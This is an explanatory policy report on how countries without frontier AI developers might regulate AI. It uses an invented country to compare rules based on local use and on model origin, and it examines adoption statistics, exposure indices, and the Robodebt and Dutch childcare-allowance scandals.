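# Regulating AI where it is used or where it is built: the choice for countries without frontier developers

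## What does it mean for AI rules to follow local use or the origin of the model?

Governments can limit the harm artificial intelligence does by regulating the companies that train AI models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of data and then produce text, images, code or predictions. They can also regulate the hospitals, banks, employers and ministries that use those models. The United States and China can do both because their companies build most of the strongest models, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. In most other countries, people use the models every day, but the companies that trained them are subject mainly to another country's laws.

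The government of a country without frontier developers has to decide how strict its AI rules should be and what that strictness should depend on. It could base strictness on local use, imposing heavier duties the more a service relies on AI and the more damage a failure would do, whichever company trained the model. Or it could base strictness on the model's origin, imposing lighter or heavier duties depending on where the model comes from and whether the law there already controls its developer.

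Halvia, an invented country, has six million people and no company that trains leading models. Its hospitals and tax office send text over the internet to a model that an American company runs in its own data centres. Its banks instead downloaded a Chinese model whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves), and they run their copy on servers in the Halvian capital.

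### From the training run to the patient

Both of Halvia's models are general-purpose, meaning that they can do many different tasks and other companies can build on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, divides the making of such systems into six stages. The developer collects and cleans data, then feeds it to the model in a pre-training run that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer's staff refine the model with chosen examples and feedback on its answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a large part of why Halvia has never tried.

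The remaining stages are system integration, deployment, and monitoring with updates, and other companies often handle them. A model becomes a system when someone connects it to an interface, filters and outside data. GPT-5 is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is a system. In Halvia, a local software firm has connected the American model to hospital records, written the instructions that steer it, and added a filter for obvious nonsense. It sells the result as a tool that drafts discharge summaries. The firm is an application developer, meaning a company that adapts someone else's model into a product for a particular use.

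The hospital that buys the tool is the deployer, and it decides which wards get the tool and whether a doctor must read each draft. The doctor is the user. The patient doesn't use the tool, but the summary is about them and they are the one a mistake would harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, assigns roles in the same way, treating an organisation that runs a system on other people, such as an employer or a public body, as the deployer.

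The tax office's own engineers, not a software firm, connected the American model to a database of returns and set it to list the ones worth auditing. So the office is both the application developer and the deployer, the auditor who opens the list is the user, and the taxpayer who gets a letter has never used the system.

Suppose the hospital tool leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, and a family doctor prescribes penicillin a week later. The American developer could have trained the model to omit less. The software firm could have made the tool copy allergies across automatically, the hospital could have insisted on a check, and the doctor on the ward could have opened the full record. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between who can deal with a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen,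 though people tend to call all three "responsible". In the allergy case these may be different parties, and regulation places a duty on one or more of the four parties that could have acted.

No one in the AI supply chain sees all of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that users know best how they will use a system and what would go wrong if it failed, but may know nothing about weaknesses that people earlier in the chain have already found.

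An organisation's role can change with what it does. If the American company kept the patient records that hospitals send it and then leaked them, *Whose Risks Count?* would treat the company as the deployer of that processing, because it was acting for itself. Roles can also change under the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law from which much of the vocabulary comes. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the Act's definitions, defines a "provider" as whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. This covers both the American developer and the Halvian software firm. The firm is also a "downstream provider", since it builds someone else's model into its system. A "deployer" is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for private purposes. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a downstream organisation that gives a system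 a new purpose the Act treats as high-risk becomes the system's provider, and the original provider must cooperate with it. Under such a rule, a Halvian hospital that used an ordinary chatbot to diagnose patients would take on a provider's duties.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on one's own data, is the hardest case. *Global AI Governance—Part 1*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, the first of three posts on an Oxford law blog, finds two readings of the AI Act. On the first, any fine-tuning makes a company a provider, with duties limited to what it changed. On the second, which the post prefers, only a change that significantly alters the risk does so. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed used a cruder test, under which anyone who spent more than ten million dollars on fine-tuning was a developer. Halvia's banks, which have fine-tuned their Chinese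 model on customer complaints, would almost certainly remain deployers under the Californian test but would become providers under the broad European reading.

### Developer states, deployer states and middle powers

Hacker and colleagues extend the division from companies to countries. Developer states are home to the companies that train the most advanced models, and deployer states are home to businesses that adapt those models. Hacker and colleagues use "deployer" for both the firm that adapts a model and the organisation that uses it, so the Halvian software company would be a deployer in their terms. They count perhaps two to four genuine developer states and place below them a grey zone of countries with important intermediaries or with firms that modify models heavily enough to count as developers. In *Global AI Governance—Part 2* (2024) they add that every developer state is also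 a deployer state, since American hospitals, for example, buy AI tools too.

Halvia is clearly a deployer state. It would enter the grey zone if one of its banks altered the Chinese model so much that the law treated the bank as a developer, and Halvian courts would then have jurisdiction over a developer.

Another common label, "middle power", has a different meaning. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, uses it for advanced economies that have some niche or lever in a world dominated by the two great AI powers, and offers the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand. Schwab and colleagues object that a test of economic advancement leaves out countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft AI laws are among the more demanding. They instead define a middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but carries weight as a market,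 as a rule-maker whose neighbours copy it, or as a negotiator. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. A country counts as hosting a frontier developer if any developer headquartered there has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold they borrow from California. By published estimates, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada have not done so, so both countries still count as middle powers.

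A small economy is a country whose market makes up a minor share of a global developer's revenue. The term describes how little a developer would lose by leaving, whereas a middle power may have influence for reasons unrelated to sales. Schwab and colleagues' list of middle powers includes India and the European Union, neither of which is a small market, as well as Singapore, which has about as many people as Halvia. Halvia is certainly a small economy. Whether it is also a middle power depends on whether its neighbours copy its laws and whether its diplomats have influence in international negotiations about AI.

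### What strictness consists of

The strictness of a country's AI law depends on at least three things: whom it binds, what it requires of them, and what the penalty is for violations. Halvia could threaten its hospitals with ruinous fines and require nothing of developers. It could also publish detailed expectations for developers with no penalty for ignoring them. Calling either approach strict or lax would leave out most of what a company needs to know.

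Who can comply with a rule depends on the duty it imposes. Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions into three kinds. A use prohibition forbids an application, such as letting software refuse a tax appeal with no official involved, and the tax office can comply without anyone's help. A capability prohibition forbids a system from being able to do something at all, such as give usable instructions for a chemical weapon. An authority has to test for that ability before release, and the duty makes most sense for whoever trained the model. An outcome prohibition forbids a harmful result, whatever the design or intent, and depends on someone reporting the harm afterwards.

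Duties can also be incomplete. Schwab and colleagues check whether a duty to report serious incidents has a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. "Hospitals should inform the ministry of significant AI problems" has a recipient but only a vague trigger, and no deadline or consequence, so a busy hospital director is likely to ignore it.

Rules also differ in legal force. Courts and authorities can enforce binding law, but they cannot directly enforce soft law, which includes guidance, codes and strategies. This difference matters a little less where a sectoral regulator, an authority that already supervises one field, licenses the organisation. Schwab and colleagues cite a guidance note from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates that is soft law, but banks that ignore it risk losing their licences.

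### What deployment exposure measures

A government that bases the strictness of its AI rules on local use needs to know roughly how much AI is used in the country. Deployment exposure is the degree to which a country's work, services and infrastructure depend on AI or could change because of it.

Economists have a way to measure part of this. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, start from the exposure of an occupation, the working time that current AI could save in it, and average across a country's workforce:

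$$n_i = \frac{\sum_j c_{ij}\, e_j}{\sum_j c_{ij}}$$

Here $e_j$ is the exposure of occupation $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the number of people in country $i$ who do that job. Suppose, using invented scores, that Halvia has 1.2 million workers in offices and professions at 0.45; 1.5 million in shops, care and trades at 0.20; and 300,000 in farming and fishing at 0.10. The weighted sum is 540,000 + 300,000 + 30,000 = 870,000, and dividing by the three million workers gives 0.29.

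That number describes a possibility. It is not a forecast of job losses or a measure of whether Halvians use AI. Use depends on what workers think of the tools, what their employers allow and the state of the labour market, which is why *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) measures adoption separately.

The average also does not measure dependence on AI. If the Halvian tax office employs 4,000 people, raising their score from zero to one would move the national figure by about 0.001. Yet if the American model went offline for a week in filing season, nobody in the country would get a refund. A government that cares about exposure for regulatory reasons has to consider both the time AI could save and the services that would stop without it, which need not rise together.

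### Three things that "origin" can mean

Arguments about origin go wrong easily because the word covers three different properties of a model.

In the legal sense, a model's origin is the place where its developer built it and whose law binds the developer. This is the sense that matters when Halvia asks whether anyone already supervises the American developer. More than one legal system can apply. Under Article 2 of the EU AI Act, the Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the European market wherever those companies are established, so an American developer that sells in Europe must follow European rules as well as American ones. Home law can also have less effect after a model is released. A Chinese authority may order the developer of the banks' model to repair a fault, but the copy in the Halvian capital stays as it is until the banks replace it.

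Origin can also refer to nationality, meaning where the company has its headquarters and which government could pressure it. This is the concern of someone who wants to keep Chinese models out of the tax office, or who fears that the US government could cut off hospitals' access to a model. The quality of the developer's safety testing has little bearing on either concern.

The last is capability, or how much the model can do, which people often confuse with the other two. The most capable models come overwhelmingly from the United States and China, so a rule for powerful models applies mostly to companies from those countries and looks like a rule about foreigners. But the EU AI Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" in *Article 3* concerns only whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, so a Halvian model would qualify on the same terms. The American developer probably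 also sells a small, cheap model alongside its best one, and the two differ in capability but have the same nationality and home law.

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, call for rules that tighten as models pass capability thresholds, regardless of where the models were built. These rules share a practical difficulty with rules based on origin, because the party that could comply most directly is usually abroad. Rules about local use avoid this difficulty because they apply to organisations within the country, such as hospitals.

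### Four options

Halvia's first option is to regulate only deployers. The health authority orders hospitals to test the summary tool on Halvian records, have a doctor sign each draft and report errors that injure someone. A hospital that ignores the order pays a fine or has to switch the tool off. After the penicillin case, the authority investigates the hospital, and perhaps the local software firm, while the American developer owes Halvia nothing. The hospital can still use whatever bargaining power it has to ask the developer for test results and better terms when it signs a contract. Hacker and colleagues see this option as attractive because a state needs no foreign help to punish deployers on its own territory.

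Halvia could also write no duties for developers and rely on the foreign laws that already bind them. It may do this by choice or simply because it has not legislated. Switzerland has almost no rules of its own for general-purpose AI, and the experts consulted by Schwab and colleagues attributed this to the reach of the EU's AI Act beyond the EU's borders. A more deliberate version is regulatory reliance, in which Halvia would accept a foreign authority's assessment, in whole or part, in place of its own. This works only if the foreign authority has assessed the version of the model that Halvia uses.

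Binding foreign developers directly is more ambitious. Halvia's parliament would pass a law that applies to any company offering a model in Halvia, with duties to test, report and repair, and fines for failing. The EU does this. Under Article 54, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, developers in third countries must appoint a representative inside the Union before they place a general-purpose model on its market, which gives the authorities someone nearby to ask for documents. Such a law is easier to pass than to enforce. Hacker and colleagues distinguish sharply between prescribing a rule for a company abroad and enforcing it, since a small state can seldom reach the people responsible or the company's assets.

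The fourth option is to let models in on conditions. Halvia tells its hospitals and tax office to buy only systems whose suppliers have met certain requirements, such as providing the results of outside safety tests. It imposes no continuing duty on the American developer, which can decline without breaking a law or paying a fine, but loses the contract if it does. The conditions can concern evidence or nationality. Schwab and colleagues find evidence conditions in Japan's 2026 procurement guideline, which is neutral about where a model comes from. Hacker and colleagues describe a draft European certification scheme for cloud services that set nationality conditions at its highest level, requiring local data storage and a global headquarters in the EU. Negotiators have since diluted the demand for data sovereignty.

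Conditions for entering a market can be hard to distinguish from direct rules on AI development. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht accepts, as a matter of legal principle, the defence that domestic law only sets terms for market entry and leaves development alone. But he argues that if the market is vital and a developer must change how it trains models to enter, the terms regulate development in effect. By the same reasoning, a condition that developers can ignore without much loss regulates only the purchase, and Halvia would have to work out which kind of condition it had written.

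These choices about rules leave open how a country obtains AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* offers four strategies for that: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. A government could combine almost any of these with any of the regulatory options.

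A country can also combine the options. Halvia might fine hospitals and banks for careless use, accept European test results for the American model, and demand extra evidence before the banks install the next Chinese one. The fines would follow local use. The different treatment of the two models would follow origin, in the legal sense if the reason is that no trusted authority has examined the Chinese model, or in the sense of nationality if the reason is that it is Chinese.

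## How heavily do countries without frontier developers depend on AI?

Microsoft estimates that 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or code on request, in the second quarter of 2026. Neither country hosts a frontier developer. The worldwide figure was 18.8%, according to a September 2026 article by the Thai news agency InfoQuest that reported Microsoft's latest estimates. The United States, whose companies train many of the strongest models, ranked 21st with 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

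| Share of people aged 15–64 using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
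| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

South Korea's AI use has risen partly because OpenAI, a California company, released GPT-5, which was much stronger in Korean than its predecessors. Korean use of ChatGPT surged after the release, and Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) links much of the growth in AI use across Asia to models that handle local languages better. A country's AI use can therefore change quickly without its government or employers doing anything.

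AI use is lower in poorer countries. Only 15.4% of working-age people in the Global South used AI in early 2026, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the International AI Safety Report that adoption is probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Limited infrastructure and skills are obstacles: in the Global South, 88.9% of people have electricity, 65.7% use the internet and 48.2% have basic digital skills. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak data, management and institutions as further obstacles.

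### How Microsoft arrives at a national figure

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft estimates AI use in each country, although it can't observe most of the people it counts. The company starts with Windows computers whose owners have agreed to send it diagnostic data, and works out what share of those users visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek, leaving out anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in the month. It multiplies that share by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet, then scales the result up for phones using each country's ordinary ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic.

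The phone step makes the strong assumption that people who use AI on phones and people who use it on computers overlap only by chance. Suppose 30% of Halvians use AI on a computer and 30% on a phone. Chance overlap would be 9%, for a total of 51%, but if the same people used AI on both, the total would be 30%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger than chance, so they expect a slight overestimate. The overestimate could be larger in countries with very high use.

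Privacy choices matter too. Where fewer people than average share their data, as in parts of Europe, the researchers blend the country's figure with the global one:

$$s = \frac{\alpha}{\bar{\alpha}}\,\gamma + \left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\bar{\alpha}}\right)\bar{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of observed users in the country who use AI, $\bar{\gamma}$ is the same share worldwide, and $\alpha$ and $\bar{\alpha}$ are the national and global rates of agreeing to share data. If Halvians agree to share data half as often as the world average, and 40% of observed Halvians use AI compared with 20% worldwide, the formula gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%. This is ten points below the observed share because many Halvians declined to share their data.

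Misra and colleagues report national results only for countries with more than two million people, so Luxembourg would have no separate figure. Where they report no national result, they pool neighbouring countries if they can. Burundi, for example, shares an East African estimate with Ethiopia, Tanzania and five others. Data for Russia, Iran and parts of China are thin.

For a regulator, though, the most important omission is AI features inside other software, such as office programs and enterprise systems. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that its measure leaves these out and covers only selected websites and apps. Halvia's discharge-summary tool is this kind of software. A ward clerk who uses it all day but never opens ChatGPT is counted as not using AI, as is the auditor who works from the tax office's list.

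### What Anthropic and OpenAI add

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compares countries' use of Claude, the AI models developed by the American company Anthropic, based on a million conversations in August 2025. It divides each country's share of the conversations by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 2 means the first share is twice the second. Israel came first at 7, followed by Singapore at 4.57, Australia at 4.10 and New Zealand at 4.05. Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

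A score of 7 means that Israel generates seven times as many Claude conversations as its population would predict. A small number of heavy users could account for that, so the score doesn't show that most Israelis use Claude. Scores are also relative, so none would change if everyone on Earth doubled their use. In Microsoft's ranking, Israel was only 13th in early 2026, at 38.1%. The difference may be partly because programming makes up 36% of Claude conversations, which would favour countries with many programmers.

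Unlike Microsoft, Anthropic can see how people use its model. After allowing for differences in the mix of tasks, Appel and colleagues found that users in low-use countries are more likely to hand over a whole task, while users in high-use countries more often go back and forth with the model or ask it to explain things. So even in a country where few people use AI, those who do may check very little of its output.

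Anthropic also sells access through an API, a connection that lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. About 77% of business use through the API involved handing tasks over to the model, compared with about half of use on the Claude website. But Anthropic's country figures cover only the website, so they leave out the most automated kind of use. They would not include the Halvian software firm that connected a model to hospital records, for example, because it would use an API.

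OpenAI publishes less than either. It ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person, using a sample of consumer messages from 2025, but doesn't give the number of messages. Murugan and colleagues note that countries can therefore be compared only by rank. The country in tenth place might generate twice as many messages per person as the one in eleventh, or almost the same number.

### From what people do to what AI could do

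Each company that supplies usage data sees only part of the market. The exposure index avoids this problem because it is based on the kinds of work a country's people do, not on their use of AI. Office and professional work accounts for most of Halvia's score of 0.29.

| Halvian occupations | Workers | Exposure score | Workers × score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices and professions | 1,200,000 | 0.45 | 540,000 | 62.1% |
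| Shops, care and trades | 1,500,000 | 0.20 | 300,000 | 34.5% |
| Farming and fishing | 300,000 | 0.10 | 30,000 | 3.4% |
| All | 3,000,000 | 0.29 | 870,000 | 100% |

If 300,000 Halvians moved from shop jobs to office jobs, the total would rise by 300,000 × 0.25 = 75,000 and the national score would become 0.315, about the same as Japan's. Halvia's rank would change even if nobody there bought or used an AI tool.

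The real occupational scores come from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. Its researchers started with Polish data that divide occupations into 29,753 tasks. They asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to score the rest. Murugan and colleagues averaged the scores within 40 occupational groups and combined these averages with employment figures for 141 countries.

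Luxembourg and Singapore have the highest AI exposure scores, at 0.37, and Burundi has the lowest, at 0.14. Luxembourg's financial industry explains much of its score, since business and administration staff account for 38.7% of the country's total exposure. In Singapore, 73.8% of workers have white-collar jobs, compared with 3.1% in Burundi. Subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for 69.3% of Burundi's total exposure because there are so many of them, though each has a low score.

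The ranking barely changes when Murugan and colleagues use two other sets of occupational scores. The rank correlations are 0.993 and 0.990, where 1 would mean an identical order. This suggests that the choice of scores matters little, but all three versions assume that an accountant in Halvia does the same work as one in Singapore. The occupational groups are also so broad that lawyers and musicians fall into the same one. The scores reflect what AI could do when the researchers made them. Models have improved a great deal since, so every country's true exposure has probably risen by an unknown amount.

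Murugan and colleagues used data from all three companies to test how well the index predicts AI use. They measured fit with R², the proportion of the differences between countries that a predictor accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They also tested two much simpler predictors, the share of workers in white-collar jobs and national income per person.

| Predictor | Claude use (114 countries) | ChatGPT rank (88 countries) | Microsoft user share (106 countries) |
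|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure index | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| White-collar share | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Income per person | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| White-collar share and income | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

The exposure index predicts AI use well, but white-collar share alone does slightly better on all three measures, and income does better on two of them. The index adds essentially nothing to a prediction that already uses both. A government can therefore make a rough estimate of how many of its people use AI from its white-collar share and income alone.

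The exposure index fits AI use well overall, but it is far off for some countries. France and Japan have nearly the same exposure, 0.319 and 0.316, but 47.8% of working-age people in France used AI in early 2026 and only 22.5% in Japan. The United Arab Emirates has the highest use in the world, but its exposure is 0.281, below Poland's 0.317. The index omits, for example, how well models handle a country's language, which affects whether people use AI.

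A labour ministry planning retraining could use the index's breakdown to see which occupations drive the national score and who works in them. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of 138 countries, mainly because more of them work in offices and sales. In the Philippines, the scores are 0.296 for women and 0.221 for men.

### Finance, health, public offices and call centres

Regulators mostly supervise industries, while the index counts occupations, and one industry can employ people in many occupations. Suppose Halvia's hospitals employ 30,000 doctors, managers and clerks (0.45 on the scores above) and 70,000 care and support staff (0.20). The hospitals' average is (13,500 + 14,000) ÷ 100,000 = 0.275, a little below the national figure. A bank staffed entirely by office workers would score 0.45. A regulator using these averages could decide that health can wait, even though one summary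 tool may already handle the records of every patient who leaves hospital.

The available usage data give only hints about particular sectors. Within the United States, Appel and colleagues found unusually high use of Claude for financial services in Florida. Washington, DC had the highest use per person, 3.82 times what its population would predict, with a lot of document editing and help with careers. The Washington figure is weak evidence about government work, because a civil servant editing a memo on the Claude website is very different from a tax office letting a model choose whom to audit.

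Business and financial tasks fell from 6% to 3% of Claude conversations between Anthropic's first dataset, from around the turn of 2025, and August 2025. The amount of financial work could still have grown if other uses grew faster. Those conversations also exclude banks that connect Claude to their own systems. Business customers on the API leaned towards programming and office administration, where a bank's automated paperwork would probably appear.

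Evidence about AI's effects is firmer for call centres. Murugan and colleagues cite a study of one large centre in which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that generative AI raised the number of problems staff resolved per hour by 15%, with bigger gains for less experienced workers. If the number of calls stays the same, the centre needs about 87% (1 ÷ 1.15) of its previous hours. It could instead take more calls, so the gain puts pressure on jobs but won't necessarily reduce them. India and the Philippines, where call centres employ many people, would face more of that pressure than most countries.

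### How many services rest on the same supplier

User counts don't show how many separate suppliers a country has. Murugan and colleagues list the 19 products that Microsoft's measure covers, but some of these products rely on the same developer's models. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, for example, and the education charity Khan Academy launched its tutor, Khanmigo, on one of them. Someone who used ChatGPT, Copilot and Khanmigo might therefore depend on OpenAI for all three.

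A government can depend heavily on one foreign model without knowing it. Suppose the government of Halvia considers twelve services critical, and they buy AI tools from six local software firms, with each firm supplying two services. No firm looks dominant. But if five of the six firms build their tools on the same American model, a single outage of that model stops ten of the twelve services. Each hospital or agency knows its own vendor, but nobody knows that ten services share a model unless someone asks the vendors which model they use.

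Ten services could also fail together without an outage. If an update makes the American model more likely to drop allergies from long documents, all the tools built on it may start making the same mistake in the same week. The Halvian banks run a Chinese model on their own servers, which protects them from losing access but not from a shared fault, because each bank's copy has any weaknesses in the original.

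Appel and colleagues found that Anthropic's API customers were only weakly sensitive to price, and that their choices seemed to depend more on what the model could do and how valuable the task was. If that holds more widely, organisations with demanding work will tend to choose from the few most capable models, and cheaper alternatives will do little to draw them away.

Halvia can't learn from international statistics how heavily it depends on AI. It needs to count the services that use AI, grouped by the model each one relies on and by how long each could operate without that model. A hospital ward that could replace its AI summary tool with typed notes for a week depends on the tool only mildly. The tax office would depend on AI more heavily if it had dismissed the staff who used to select returns by hand.

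### Exposure that arrives from abroad

A country can also depend on AI used in other countries. Tajikistan's score is low, at 0.222, because relatively few of its people do office work. But in 2024 Tajiks working abroad sent home $6.8 billion, equal to 47.9% of GDP. About four-fifths of recorded transfers come from Russia, which scores 0.298. If AI reduces demand for those workers in Russia, families in Tajikistan lose income regardless of AI use at home. When Murugan and colleagues account for these transfers, Tajikistan's score rises to 0.300, which moves it from the bottom quarter of countries to around the top quarter.

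The adjustment is generous, giving Tajikistan a score of 0.300, practically the same as Russia's, as though almost all Tajik income came from abroad. A simple weighted average, with domestic output weighted at 1 and transfers at 0.479, would give about 0.25. A national average is also a poor guide to migrants' jobs. Russia's score covers all its workers, including bank staff and civil servants in Moscow, and a Tajik on a building site there may face much less competition from AI than the average suggests.

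The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The adjustment raises the scores of 18 of the 19 countries where transfers exceed 10% of GDP. Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador each receive transfers worth about a quarter of GDP, more than 80% of it from the United States. The latest data on which country sends money to which are from 2021, so they don't reflect recent changes in migration.

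Trade is a second route, which Murugan and colleagues discuss but do not measure. A call centre in Manila that answers calls for an American bank depends on the bank's decisions. Philippine law can require the centre to use AI carefully, but if the bank replaces the centre with an automated service, there may be no Philippine deployer left to regulate. Estimating this exposure would require data on who buys a country's services and how easily they could switch to software.

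### Could a number decide how strict the rules are?

Suppose Halvia's parliament requires hospitals to test AI tools before using them, but only once 40% of adults use AI. South Korea would have crossed that threshold between the first and second quarters of 2026, when its estimated share reached 40.6%, even if nothing had changed in its hospitals. The estimate also depends on how many people share their data with Microsoft. When few people do, the estimate for a high-use country is pulled down towards the global average, so a population that cared more about privacy could end up with weaker protection in its hospitals.

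Writing the exposure index into the law would cause the opposite problem, because the index could lag behind actual AI use. Moving a tenth of Halvia's workforce from shops to offices might take a decade and would add only 0.025 to its score, whereas a hospital can install an AI tool in a month.

Both numbers also measure the wrong quantity. Expected harm from a tool depends roughly on how many people its output affects, how often it makes a dangerous mistake, how often nobody catches the mistake, and how bad the result is. Suppose 200,000 Halvian shop workers use a chatbot to write product descriptions, while hospitals use a tool that writes 400,000 discharge summaries a year. If one summary in a thousand leaves out an allergy and doctors miss one omission in ten, the tool puts 40 patients a year in danger. Errors in the product descriptions lead to some refunds. Microsoft's method could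 count all 200,000 shop workers as AI users, but would count nobody in the hospitals unless they also used a chatbot.

National figures on AI exposure and use track some risks better than others. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. Exposure is a sensible starting point for the labour market, since it describes the work that AI could take over. The risk from malfunctions depends on the use of AI in particular services, which none of the national figures capture. The risk from malicious use may have nothing to do with a country's exposure or use. A Halvian pensioner who loses savings to a caller with a cloned voice may never have used AI, and the caller may live on another continent.

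Tying the strictness of AI rules to national exposure would give Burundi the lightest duties in the world, although its people can be targets of AI-assisted fraud like anyone else. If users in low-use countries delegate whole tasks to AI more often, as the Claude data suggest, each use there could also carry more risk, particularly in a clinic with no second doctor to check the result.

National figures are good enough for some decisions. A labour ministry can use exposure figures to choose where to offer retraining first, and a regulator with ten inspectors can use sector surveys to decide whom to visit. But deciding how strict a duty should be requires information about the individual service, which the authorities that license banks and hospitals are best placed to collect. Halvia's health authority could ask every hospital which AI tools it relies on, how many patients each one affects,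 who checks the output, which model the tool runs on, and how long the ward could manage without it. The summary tool would top the list, because it affects 400,000 discharges a year and only a hurried doctor checks its output.

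## Which risks can a local deployer control?

Suppose Halvia's health authority has put the discharge-summary tool first on its list of AI tools and must now decide what to order the hospital to do. The hospital can make a doctor read every draft, but it can't repair a fault that arose while the American developer was training the model. It also can't stop a gang in another country from using AI to break into its computers, a danger it would face even if it had never bought an AI tool.

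A duty reduces a risk only if the organisation that owes it can act on that risk, so a government needs to know which organisation could do so in each case.

### When the deployer causes the harm

The organisation that uses a system decides almost alone which task to give it, which local data to feed it, how closely staff check the results, and how people can challenge a decision. Australia and the Netherlands both got these choices badly wrong with software much simpler than today's AI models.

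Australia's Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA. The department took a person's income for a whole year and assumed they had earned it evenly.

Suppose someone earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for thirteen fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. They earned A$19,500 that year, or an average of A$750 over 26 fortnights. Applying that average to every fortnight makes them appear to have A$9,750 of undeclared income from the months on benefits, and to owe money back. The arithmetic is correct, but it was a mistake to treat an average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.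 A far more capable program following the same rule would have raised the same false debts.

The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it. According to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging.

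*Accountability and justice*, a paper arguing for an official inquiry, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later government's statement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000, perhaps because it counts people differently.

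The commission heard 115 witnesses over 46 days. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). In a sealed chapter, it also recommended investigating politicians and officials. That chapter was made public almost two and a half years later, after the investigations had ended, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, which also links the scheme to a number of suicides.

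The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents who claimed childcare allowance as fraudsters, about 26,000 of them by one estimate. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry into the years 2013 to 2019, examines three of the authority's practices. Under "all or nothing", a parent who made an error could lose the whole allowance, not just the disputed part. Under "80/20", the authority acted against whole groups of parents and accepted that some of them would be law-abiding people with no means of redress. A parent found to have acted with "malice or gross negligence" couldn't arrange to repay in instalments.

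Parliament wrote the law without a hardship clause, and the administrative courts applied it harshly until October 2019. In 2017 the National Ombudsman warned about the treatment of several hundred families, and later reports showed that the problem was much wider.

The authority also used a model that scored applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. It is hard to say how much of the harm came from the scores. Amnesty International presents the scandal as discrimination through algorithms, while the parliamentary committee blamed the legislators, the ministries and the courts. But the committee's terms of reference left out risk profiles that included nationality, which the Dutch data protection agency had investigated, so its silence on the model is not evidence that the model was harmless. Parliament then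 commissioned a second inquiry into how the injustice could have happened. The resulting report is the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law").

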